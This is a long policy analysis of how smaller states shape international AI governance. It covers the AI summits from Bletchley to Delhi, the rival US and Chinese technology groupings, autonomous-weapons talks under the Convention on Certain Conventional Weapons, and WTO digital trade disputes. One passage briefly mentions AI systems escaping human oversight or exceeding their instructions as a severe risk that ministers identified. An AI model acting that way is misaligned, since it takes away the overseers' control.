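The host chooses the summit's name, which affects which ministries and companies think the meeting concerns them. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, France chose "Action" and India chose "Impact". The host also decides who may come. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the first summit as a closed event on AI risks, whereas India let in some 300,000 people.

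Working groups do most of the preparation, and the host decides their subjects. India set up seven, one of which dealt with safety, and chaired them all alongside foreign co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*. A government appointed as co-chair has a share in the result and is less likely to disown it. France had done this on a larger scale when it made India co-chair of the whole Paris summit.

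Drafting is the host's strongest power, because governments settle the text before their leaders arrive. EU members approved the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft of the Delhi text circulated on 10 February 2026, matches the final version almost word for word. A delegation that first objected in Delhi would have been too late. Governments with few officials to follow the preparations therefore have the least influence, like WTO members that cannot afford to send a delegate.

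The only work left for the summit itself was collecting signatures. The declaration came out a day after the meeting closed. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had explained the delay by saying "We are just trying to maximize the number", according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*.

That ambition limits the host's control, because a government that wants every signature has to consider what each signatory will accept, especially the United States and China. France kept the word "inclusive" and lost the American signature, which gave India good reason to expect that the United States would again refuse to sign. A frontier state can therefore reshape a summit text without a veto if the host wants its signature badly enough.

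### What India did and what it obtained

India has repeatedly used its veto in trade talks. It had no veto at the summit, but it did not need one to shape the declaration, which follows the seven themes India organised the summit around, from skills and scientific research to energy-efficient AI. Each theme has at least one accompanying product, and the most prominent are a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meaning wider and cheaper access to computing power and other basic resources, and a collection of successful AI projects for other countries to copy.

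The South Centre considers this proof that a host can place developing countries' needs at the centre of the global agenda. The declaration gives them much less than this claim suggests. "Voluntary" appears ten times, and in most cases governments only "take note" of what was produced. The declaration commits no money and does not mention developing countries as a group, though even the Bletchley declaration did so. In Delhi, UN Secretary-General Guterres called for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and computing power in developing countries, but the signatories left it out of the declaration.

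India also lost some of its own wording. The consultancy DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that a planned "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of testing tools, became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. It adds that "inclusivity" disappeared, although Prime Minister Narendra Modi had made it a central theme of his speech. It also reports that outside pressure appears to have softened parts of the text, but does not name the source.

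DGA Group is only one source, but the names of the working groups support its account. The Carnegie Endowment lists one on "safe and trusted AI" and another on "inclusion for social empowerment". The matching headings in the declaration are "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The words "safe" and "inclusion" were already gone from the headings in the 10 February draft.

The United States is the most likely source of both changes. It had reportedly objected to "inclusive" in Paris, and it had already removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, led its delegation in Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he dismissed "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government then endorsed the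 declaration. Brookings suggests that it could do so because everything in the text was voluntary. Paraguay, the only country to join the United States in voting against the UN scientific panel a week earlier, also signed.

According to DGA Group, the EU also reportedly withheld support from specific products that it thought duplicated UN work, although it endorsed the declaration.

India's commercial gains were larger than its diplomatic ones. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the investment announced around the summit at $200 billion. Vaishnaw claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Companies may not spend all the money they have committed. India also joined Pax Silica, an American grouping on technology supply chains, during the summit. *World Leaders Near Declaration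 on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) describes an event that was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, where foreign AI companies announced partnerships with Indian ones. China barely took part in the summit but signed the declaration.

The companies' promises changed in the same direction. In Seoul, governments welcomed Frontier AI Safety Commitments from developers. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments instead cover data on how people use AI and better testing in languages other than English.

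### Why the safety language disappeared

Demand from developing states is the most obvious explanation for the summits' new focus. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the UN's consultation, and Brookings attributes the change to a widespread fear of being excluded from AI. A larger membership may also have made it harder to agree on anything specific.

The declarations don't fit this explanation well. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines endorsed the severe-risk language at Seoul in a statement that also promised help with skills and research, and nothing in it suggests that they had to give up one to get the other. The Delhi declaration provides neither financing nor technology transfer, which developing countries usually demand and the G77 had requested only a month before. According to DGA Group, India's own plans included a commons with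 "safety" in its name.

American opposition explains the wording in Delhi better, but it cannot explain how the change began, because the American government of the time supported both the Bletchley and Seoul texts. The Seoul leaders' declaration of May 2024 already calls the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". France had therefore dropped "safety" from the title eight months before Donald Trump returned to the White House. Vice President J.D. Vance's complaint about "hand-wringing about safety" came later, at the Paris summit itself.

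Commercial interest is consistent with the timing of that first step but cannot fully explain it. CSIS judged that President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI. India sought investment and customers for its technology industry. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, argue that every summit has been a contest between the host's ambitions and the AI industry's, and that the original safety aim weakened along the way. However, Britain and South Korea also wanted AI investment, and their summits produced the strongest safety texts.

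Most likely, the hosts' commercial interests moved the summits away from safety, and American opposition then removed most of the safety content that remained. Demand from developing states helps to explain which subjects replaced it. The conclusion about American opposition is the least certain because it rests on one consultancy's account, a comparison of headings and the known preferences of the American government. Direct proof would require the Indian drafts from before 10 February.

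Work on safety continued outside the declaration. Bengio, who would soon co-chair the UN panel, presented the International AI Safety Report in Delhi. The report is a review by international experts and covers tests for dangerous capabilities and commitments that take effect when a model passes a set threshold. Governments' safety institutes also still meet as a network, which the renamed American institute convenes. These efforts do not need 87 signatures, but they do not commit any government to act on what the experts find.

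Switzerland, which endorsed the Bletchley, Seoul ministerial and Delhi texts, will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The Swiss government's choice of a name and working groups will show what it wants from the summit well before it proposes a declaration. It could take up the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul, but it would then have to choose, as France and India did, between the text it wants and an American signature. It must also avoid repeating the work of the second UN Dialogue, which will be held the same year.

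### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

While the summits produced voluntary texts, the United States and China were each building their own grouping. The US State Department runs the American one, Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, the metals that many electronic components need. At its second summit, in June 2026, the EU, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama joined, bringing the number of signatories to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

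Small states receive practical help rather than a say in AI rules. The State Department's first project is a system for tracing shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals to speed up customs clearance. Panama's ports and customs authorities will test it. The department expects to award three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total, a twentieth of the fund Guterres proposed.

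In Delhi, Kratsios argued that a focus on "speculative risks" shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and that a lack of finance and technical skill holds them back. He announced new programmes at America's export and development banks and a corps of technical volunteers. The G77 had asked for much the same help through the UN, but the American version pays for American products, and each government negotiates it separately.

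China's grouping is more formal. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai a year later. Its headquarters will probably be there. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. At the same conference, China's state planning agency issued an action plan covering computing, open ecosystems, security governance and five other areas. Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. They don't name the 29 signatories, so it is unclear how many countries belong to both groupings.

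### Rival offers and a small state's bargaining power

A second supplier gives a small state more bargaining power. If the American terms are poor, it can turn to China, and the threat to do so may be enough to improve them. This works best for a state that has something the suppliers want, such as Panama's canal and ports, Chile's minerals, or India's huge market. Most small states can offer little except their vote at the UN.

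Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that even the larger states have much leverage over how the frontier states build AI. He told Perrigo that because so few countries produce frontier systems, those that do can largely disregard the views of the others. The United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent.

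Leicht's argument is weaker if, as Kratsios says, more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI services live outside the United States. Few of those users' governments control a market large enough to matter alone, but they would have a powerful bargaining tool if they acted together, because American companies need the revenue to pay for their data centres.

Whether rival offers split a coalition depends on the conditions attached to them. Suppose a bloc has an even chance of winning a UN fund worth 5 to each member if it holds out. Holding out is then worth 2.5 to each. If a frontier state offers one member 3 to accept a weaker text, that member gains by leaving, and the others' chances fall. If the 3 comes with no conditions, the member can take it and still support the bloc. Failure at the UN would then hurt it less, but because it needs the fund less,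 it may also put less effort into winning it.

There is little evidence so far that the American offers have had the first effect. Five of the countries that joined Pax Silica in June belong to the G77: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama. Ten days later, El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue in Geneva, and Costa Rica's ambassador had led the drafting of the Dialogue's rules. Neither country had to choose between Pax Silica and the UN process, but members had not yet been asked to support anything in the UN process that the United States would have to pay for. A G77 demand for compulsory funding would be the real test, because some members would have to press it on a government that already helps them.

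Membership could also become exclusive. In Paris, Vance warned governments that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported. A state that rules out Chinese suppliers to join an American programme gives up the threat of turning to them, which had won it good terms. It then depends on American export policy, which can change suddenly. In July 2026 Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the Brookings briefing on the summer's meetings, argued that an American embargo on Anthropic's newest AI models had badly damaged the US government's hopes of exporting American AI.

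The rivalry does little to help small states secure rules against catastrophic risks. Frontier states and their customers bargain over chips, finance and access, and a supplier that insists on strict safety conditions may lose the customer to its rival. Pax Silica does not include China, so its members cannot use it to settle limits that both frontier states would have to accept. A small state that wanted such limits could make them a condition of joining either grouping, but it would be using its own bargaining power to secure a benefit that every other country would share.

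## Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule in Geneva

Most smaller states want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but a few military powers have used the consensus rule to keep negotiations from starting. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Activists say autonomous armed drones have already struck targets in a few conflict zones but are not yet widely used, according to an AP report carried by the American television station WFTV.

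Countries without an advanced arms industry have good reason to worry about autonomous weapons. Campaigners warn in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's report *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* that the weapons are relatively cheap to make and could multiply quickly. A hostile neighbour or an armed group might therefore soon have them in large numbers. Governments can already watch the technology develop in Ukraine and Sudan, which makes this danger easier to explain to voters than an unlikely catastrophe. Unlike the G77 in New York, the states that want a treaty have mainly asked for rules, not money.

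### The convention and its expert group

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols on particular weapons. It now has five protocols and 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Russia could stay out of a protocol on autonomous weapons, but the consensus rule also lets it stop the other parties from negotiating one under the convention.

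Smaller states have used this veto too. In 2021 the expert group on autonomous weapons could not agree on a report. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, India and Cuba were the main objectors to the draft. The Belgian chair then had to issue it as a summary on his own responsibility. Cuba now supports a binding protocol.

In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so governments could work on the contents before deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a *rolling text*, a single draft that he revised as delegations commented.

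The hardest argument was over how much control a person must keep. The rolling text required "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which allows the degree of control to vary with the circumstances. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Australia, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom, among others, supported the phrase in 2025, while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. Russia found the phrase too subjective. The American delegation said that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, contains no such requirement.

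Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" altogether and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. She connects this with a dispute in the US a few weeks earlier. The AI company Anthropic had refused to drop its ban on using its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance, and the US government had responded by designating it a "supply chain risk".

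### How support for negotiations grew

At the expert group's session in September 2025, 42 states declared that the rolling text was a good enough basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin. Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland had drafted the statement, according to a Brazilian-led working paper published by the United Nations (2025). Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined in November, bringing the total to 46, according to *Will states take the next step in 2026?*, an article by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty.

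The official version of the statement (United Nations, 2025) lists Kiribati, Nauru, Lesotho and Sierra Leone among its supporters, along with France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan. This is a single-issue coalition, and some of its members have declared their own military interest in autonomous weapons. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the United Kingdom are not on the list.

Support grew most in March 2026, when a group of African states joined. Varella counted just over 40 supporters at the start of that week's session and more than 70 at the end. By August, the supporters included 66 of the convention's 128 parties, just over half, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The campaign also counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument in principle, including states outside the convention and states that had not said they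 were ready to negotiate on this text.

### What the September report left out

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. For the first time, the parties agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. They also agreed that complying with the law requires control and human judgment, and that accountability cannot pass to a machine.

Several clauses had disappeared from the report in the last week. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records a debate on the report a few days later. Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews for modified systems and of requirements that the weapons be predictable, reliable and traceable. Norway regretted that the report did not require a human to authorise major changes to a system's mission or targets. Brazil said the prohibitions had become weaker.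 Austria blamed "a few delegations" for late changes without naming them.

These clauses were the closest to the concerns about frontier AI. Requiring a person to approve any change of mission in effect forbids a system from exceeding its instructions, and ministers at Seoul in 2024 had named escape from human oversight as a severe risk. The American delegate said the group needed more time on when and how to review modified systems, but did not reject the idea. By then, however, the parties had discussed autonomous weapons for over ten years.

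Supporters of a treaty accepted the weaker report because they wanted to use it as the basis for negotiations. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, described the group's mandate with twelve synonyms for "finished" so that nobody could propose simply extending it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November for a review conference, where they assess the convention and decide on future work. Julian Thöni of Switzerland presided. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Before the meeting, Excélsior had reported that Russia was trying to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference.

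The dispute had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, but it delayed the conference's work, and such delays favour whichever side prefers no decision. Because of it, the organisers cancelled some formal meetings, and delegates did much of the bargaining behind closed doors. The parties also never reviewed how states were carrying out the existing protocols, which Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called "very unfortunate", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). A year earlier, the parties had struggled to find anyone to chair their annual meeting and then cut it to 31 minutes.

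Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. The table uses the wording Løvold reports.

| When | Wording under discussion |
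|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" offered as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
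| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Each concession was meant to win over Russia and the United States, but Russia kept objecting. Its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Negotiators often claim that their government won't let them compromise, because the other side must then concede more to get agreement. The majority had no comparable limit and wanted some result from the conference, and at three in the morning it still preferred a weak text to none.

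The change of verb probably matters less than the change of noun. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. But its mandate specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument, which the parties could adopt in 2028 as a set of guidelines.

### Who opposed what

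Press reports differ on who the opponents were. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, relaying the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names only the United States and Russia. It also quotes Thöni, the president, as saying that "some delegations" objected to the word "negotiate". In the AP report, advocacy groups mostly blame Russia.

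Most of the difference comes from treating opposition to binding rules and refusal of a particular word as the same thing. All three states opposed binding rules, or at least voted that way on 29 October, when the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus cast the only votes against a UN resolution that urged states to negotiate. The evidence that Russia refused the word "negotiate" to the end comes mainly from Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. His account is the most detailed, and the Reuters and RTS reports don't contradict it. Løvold's account doesn't show Israel blocking any wording during the conference.

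Russia's delegate had already argued in September that there was no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions". The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings, to clarify how existing law applies. In early October it proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reports. Russia's objection was enough to stop the text, so the American delegation never had to show whether it would have blocked a negotiating mandate alone.

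China, the other frontier state, abstained in October. In September its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate everyone could accept. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French institute Ifri calls this calculated ambiguity, since China says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. China can therefore side with the majority in public without accepting any limit on its own weapons.

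The European military powers were more favourable but avoided a confrontation. France said the new mandate could be for negotiations, but added that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument" without demanding negotiations. The United Kingdom asked for a new mandate with broad support. India, which trains no frontier models but has a large army, wanted more time for deliberation. States in Geneva therefore divided mainly by their military interests, and only partly by whether they train frontier models.

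Løvold slightly overstates the outcome in concluding that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. The United States had wanted a five-year mandate and an explicitly non-binding result, but the mandate lasts two years and leaves the legal status open. Russia had wanted a discussion forum but accepted an instruction to produce a text. A diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Russia and the United States gave up little, however, because either can refuse the text in 2028.

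### What the majority can do next

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Austria led the sponsors, who included Kiribati, Tonga and Sierra Leone. In October 2026 the vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The timing suggests that this was also a committee vote and that the full Assembly has yet to decide.

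These majorities would be large enough to start treaty negotiations in New York, but they overstate the support for doing so. The 2025 resolution only called on the convention's parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiation", so a government could vote for it without agreeing to move the talks. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, the resolution also did not mandate further informal consultations like those that 96 states had attended that May.

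Several supporters of a treaty have said they do not want to move the talks out of the convention. South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate in September but warned against taking the subject outside the convention. Brazil called the convention the best path but said it would not follow it indefinitely. South Korea and Singapore, which did not call for immediate negotiations, also wanted the work to stay in Geneva. These public statements weaken the coalition's main threat, which is to negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

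Opponents of a separate treaty nevertheless seem to take the threat of one seriously, since they would have little reason to object if they expected it to have no effect. Russia voted against the Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) objects that they pursue "an unacceptable goal". In September 2026 Russia's delegate said that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive. India warned against parallel rules and against stigmatising new technologies.

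States could try to force a vote within the convention. The standard rules of UN conferences let a majority settle procedural points, for example by voting on a challenge to the president's ruling. A vote might have ended the dispute over observers in November, but the parties also disagreed about the rules of procedure and have a long tradition of not voting. A procedural vote would not have produced a negotiating mandate, which is a matter of substance.

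Article 8 of the convention lets any party propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties for their views and, if a majority agrees, must convene a conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 parties, and 66 had declared themselves ready to negotiate by August. In September, Panama suggested exploring this route.

The margin is too narrow to rely on, because a government that is willing to negotiate by consensus may not be willing to override Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol the same way as the original convention, which governments adopted in 1980 without a vote. Opponents could attend and argue that this restores their veto. A majority can therefore start negotiations under Article 8 but may be unable to adopt a protocol.

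Willing states can negotiate outside the Geneva talks by calling their own conference and writing its rules. They have done this with landmines and cluster munitions, and did much the same with nuclear weapons through the General Assembly.

### Treaties without the main military powers

| Treaty | Why supporters left the existing forum | How they adopted the text | Parties | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
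| Landmines, 1997 | A 1996 revision of the weapons convention's rules still allowed most anti-personnel mines | Conference in Oslo whose rules allowed a two-thirds vote | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | The convention's 2006 review conference refused a mandate to negotiate a ban | Conference in Dublin, without a vote | About 110 | The same five, and Brazil |
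| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Nuclear-armed states would not negotiate a ban | UN conference convened by the General Assembly, by 122 votes to 1 | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states and all NATO members |

Advocates of such treaties say they change what even non-members consider acceptable. A ban stigmatizes the weapon, banks and manufacturers react, and governments that never signed must justify any use to allies that did. The landmine treaty is the best evidence. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties worldwide fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The United States never joined, but it barely used anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016.

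The treaty was only partly responsible for this. The United States had banned exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and several large wars ended around the time it entered into force. Clearance programmes also saved lives in countries that had not signed. Still, governments that had promised to destroy their mines destroyed tens of millions of them, which is hard to explain without that commitment.

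Critics reply that these treaties bind the wrong states. In the September debate, Singapore's delegate said that a binding instrument could hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian attack. The expert group's chair, In den Bosch, said in March 2026 that the talks would miss Guterres's 2026 deadline for a binding instrument, and Al-Monitor (2026) listed the landmine treaty withdrawals among the pressures on the talks.

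The withdrawals from the landmine treaty support the critics in one respect, since the countries most threatened by a non-member decided they could no longer accept the ban. But about 160 states remained. The treaty has worked best among governments that did not expect to need landmines and worst among those facing an enemy that used them.

In practice, the nuclear ban is the weakest of the three. No nuclear-armed state has dismantled a warhead because of it. In 2017 the United States, Britain and France said they would never join and would not accept any claim that the treaty shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. Their statement suggests that they saw some risk in the norm, but not that the norm has changed their policy.

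Autonomous weapons fall somewhere between mines and nuclear warheads. As with mines, many countries can make or buy them, so even a treaty without the great powers could restrain many potential users. If France, Germany and the United Kingdom joined, as they joined the landmine and cluster munition treaties but not the nuclear ban, the treaty would also cover important arms industries. They are unlikely to do so before 2028 because their delegations insist on working within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

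However, a stigma against autonomous weapons would be harder to establish than one against mines. Investigators can identify a mine from its fragments, but a drone that selected its own target leaves much the same wreckage as one directed by a pilot. The only difference may be software, which the owner can change in minutes, so a state could sign the treaty, keep its drones and add the forbidden function in wartime. Autonomous weapons also promise larger military advantages than mines did by the 1990s, and armies are still learning what the weapons can do. The ICRC (2026) treats this last point as a reason to act quickly, because the risks will be far harder to contain once armies have deployed such weapons widely.

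A treaty made outside the convention can also give the majority more leverage inside it. In 2011, three years after the cluster munitions ban, the United States and other major producers supported a weaker protocol in Geneva that would have outlawed only munitions made before 1980. About fifty states refused their consent because they feared it would legitimize the remaining weapons, and the protocol failed. The consensus rule helped the smaller states because they already had a treaty and lost little by rejecting another. In 2028 they could similarly refuse a text that merely restates existing law, but without their own treaty on autonomous weapons, refusing would leave them with no agreement.

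## Digital trade rules at the World Trade Organization

At the WTO, developing countries have used the consensus rule to block the largest economies. They have removed whole subjects from the agenda, delayed a treaty on customs procedures and, in March 2026, let a 28-year-old ban on digital tariffs lapse. Such refusals hurt more in trade than elsewhere because exporters can count the sales they lose. But developing countries have gained less from them over time, as the large economies have found other places to make deals.

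### Medicines and patents at Doha, 2001

The WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, requires members to grant twenty-year patents on medicines, with extra time for poorer countries to comply. It also allows *compulsory licences*, which let another manufacturer make a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for a payment. Members disagreed about when a government could issue one, and the question was most urgent for HIV. Patented HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient per year, while the Indian company Cipla offered copies in February 2001 for $350. Thirty-nine drug companies were suing the South African government over a law meant to bring in cheaper medicines, and the United States had started a WTO case against Brazil's patent law.

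The African Group asked the WTO to discuss the problem. Brazil, India and others joined it, and eventually about sixty countries supported a common draft declaring that nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent" governments from protecting public health. These countries had leverage because the United States and the European Union needed developing countries' consent to launch a new round of trade talks at the Doha conference that November, after a failed attempt in Seattle two years earlier. It also helped that the companies dropped their lawsuit in April after a public outcry. In October, while letters containing anthrax were killing people in the United States, the American health secretary threatened to override the German company Bayer's patent on an antibiotic. That made it harder for his government to object when poorer countries wanted to override patents on AIDS drugs.

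Ministers declared that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent members from taking measures to protect public health". This wording is weaker than the coalition's draft because it interprets the agreement without creating an exemption. But the declaration confirms that each member may choose its own grounds for compulsory licences and decide what counts as a national emergency. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil had issued licences for HIV drugs by 2007.

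Countries without drug factories gained less, because TRIPS required a licensed manufacturer to sell mainly in its home market. Members agreed on a workaround in 2003, but it is so cumbersome that only Rwanda is known to have imported medicines through it, from Canada. Even so, poor states had changed how the WTO interprets a rule that rich states wrote, which is why some writers on AI agreements cite Doha as a precedent.

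### Cancún, 2003

The Doha conference also contributed to the collapse at Cancún two years later. The European Union wanted the new round to cover investment, competition policy, government purchasing and customs procedures, known as the "Singapore issues" after the 1996 conference that first took them up. India held out until ministers agreed that negotiations on these issues would begin only after a further decision "by explicit consensus". The chair, Qatar's trade minister, added that any member could hold up the talks until it was ready to join that consensus. Opponents at Cancún could therefore block the talks simply by withholding their agreement.

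Two groups of developing countries held out there. The G22 demanded deeper cuts in rich countries' farm subsidies. The G90, made up of the African Union, the ACP Group and the least-developed countries, rejected the Singapore issues, partly because its members had too few officials to negotiate four more subjects. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali had also asked rich countries to end the cotton subsidies that lowered prices for their own farmers. The draft text mainly offered them help to diversify out of cotton. This hardened the African delegations' position before the final deadlock between Botswana and South Korea over the Singapore issues.

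Narlikar and Tussie, writing soon afterwards, found that the coalitions had won none of their demands, but the coalitions won some within a year. In the summer of 2004, members dropped every Singapore issue except customs procedures and agreed to abolish farm export subsidies, though they did not adopt a binding decision to do so until 2015. Investment stayed off the agenda until 2017, when a group of members took it up without the rest. The coalitions achieved far less on domestic farm subsidies. They could keep a subject out of the talks by refusing to negotiate on it, but cutting these subsidies required rich countries to reduce their own spending.

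Robert Zoellick, then the US Trade Representative, blamed the "won't do" countries and sought agreements with willing ones. Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala and Peru soon left the G22, and the United States later concluded trade agreements with all of them except Ecuador. Those agreements protect drug companies' test data, normally for five years, which can keep a cheaper copy off the market even after a government issues a compulsory licence. Through bilateral deals, some governments thus gave up part of what they had won at Doha.

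### India's veto, 2014

Customs procedures, the surviving Singapore issue, became the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which ministers approved in Bali in December 2013. It commits members to simplify border paperwork. In return India wanted protection for its public food stocks. Its government buys rice and wheat from farmers at set prices and sells the grain cheaply to the poor, and WTO rules measure the subsidy in such purchases with a formula:

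subsidy = (government price − reference price) × eligible quantity

The formula compares the government's purchase price with a reference price from 1986–88, so inflation alone creates a subsidy on paper. Suppose grain cost 100 a tonne then and costs 300 now, and the government pays the market price. Farmers gain nothing over the market, yet the formula produces a subsidy of 200 a tonne. If the whole crop is eligible, that equals two-thirds of the crop's value, compared with India's limit of 10 percent.

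Members promised in Bali not to bring disputes against existing stockholding programmes while they looked for a permanent solution, which they hoped to reach by 2017. India feared that the promise would expire then. Its new government, elected in May 2014, refused to let members add the customs agreement to the WTO's rules by the 31 July deadline. Bolivia, Cuba and Venezuela openly backed India, but most developing countries wanted the agreement, and some members discussed applying it among themselves.

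After four months the United States and India settled. On 27 November all members confirmed that the truce would last until they adopted a permanent solution, and on the same day they cleared the customs agreement for ratification. India's clarification required no immediate concession from the others, and India was holding up a customs agreement they badly wanted. Members still haven't agreed on a permanent solution. The truce covers only programmes that were running in 2013, so a country that began stockholding later gained nothing from India's stand.

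### The ban on digital tariffs

In May 1998 WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", such as downloaded software and films. Members had to renew this promise, usually called the e-commerce moratorium, by consensus about every two years. According to *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), it was a political commitment that nobody could enforce through a WTO dispute, though no member ever broke it. It lapsed after the Seattle and Cancún conferences because both had failed over other subjects.

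Each renewal of the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions gave opponents bargaining power. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Sri Lanka kept threatening to block renewal until the last days of that year's conference, and members set an expiry date for the first time. Two years later they moved the date to 31 March 2026 at the latest and did not mention a further renewal.

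Members never defined "electronic transmission." India, Indonesia and South Africa have read the promise not to impose tariffs on these transmissions narrowly. On their reading, it covers the signal that carries a film but not the film itself, so a government could tax the film. A mixed group that includes Japan, Chile and Costa Rica thinks the promise covers the content too, since the signal is worth almost nothing. The promise would then extend to data hosting and digital applications, and presumably to a subscription to a foreign AI model. Indonesia acted on the narrow reading in 2018 by creating a tariff category for software and other downloads, though it set the rate at zero.

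### How much revenue is at stake

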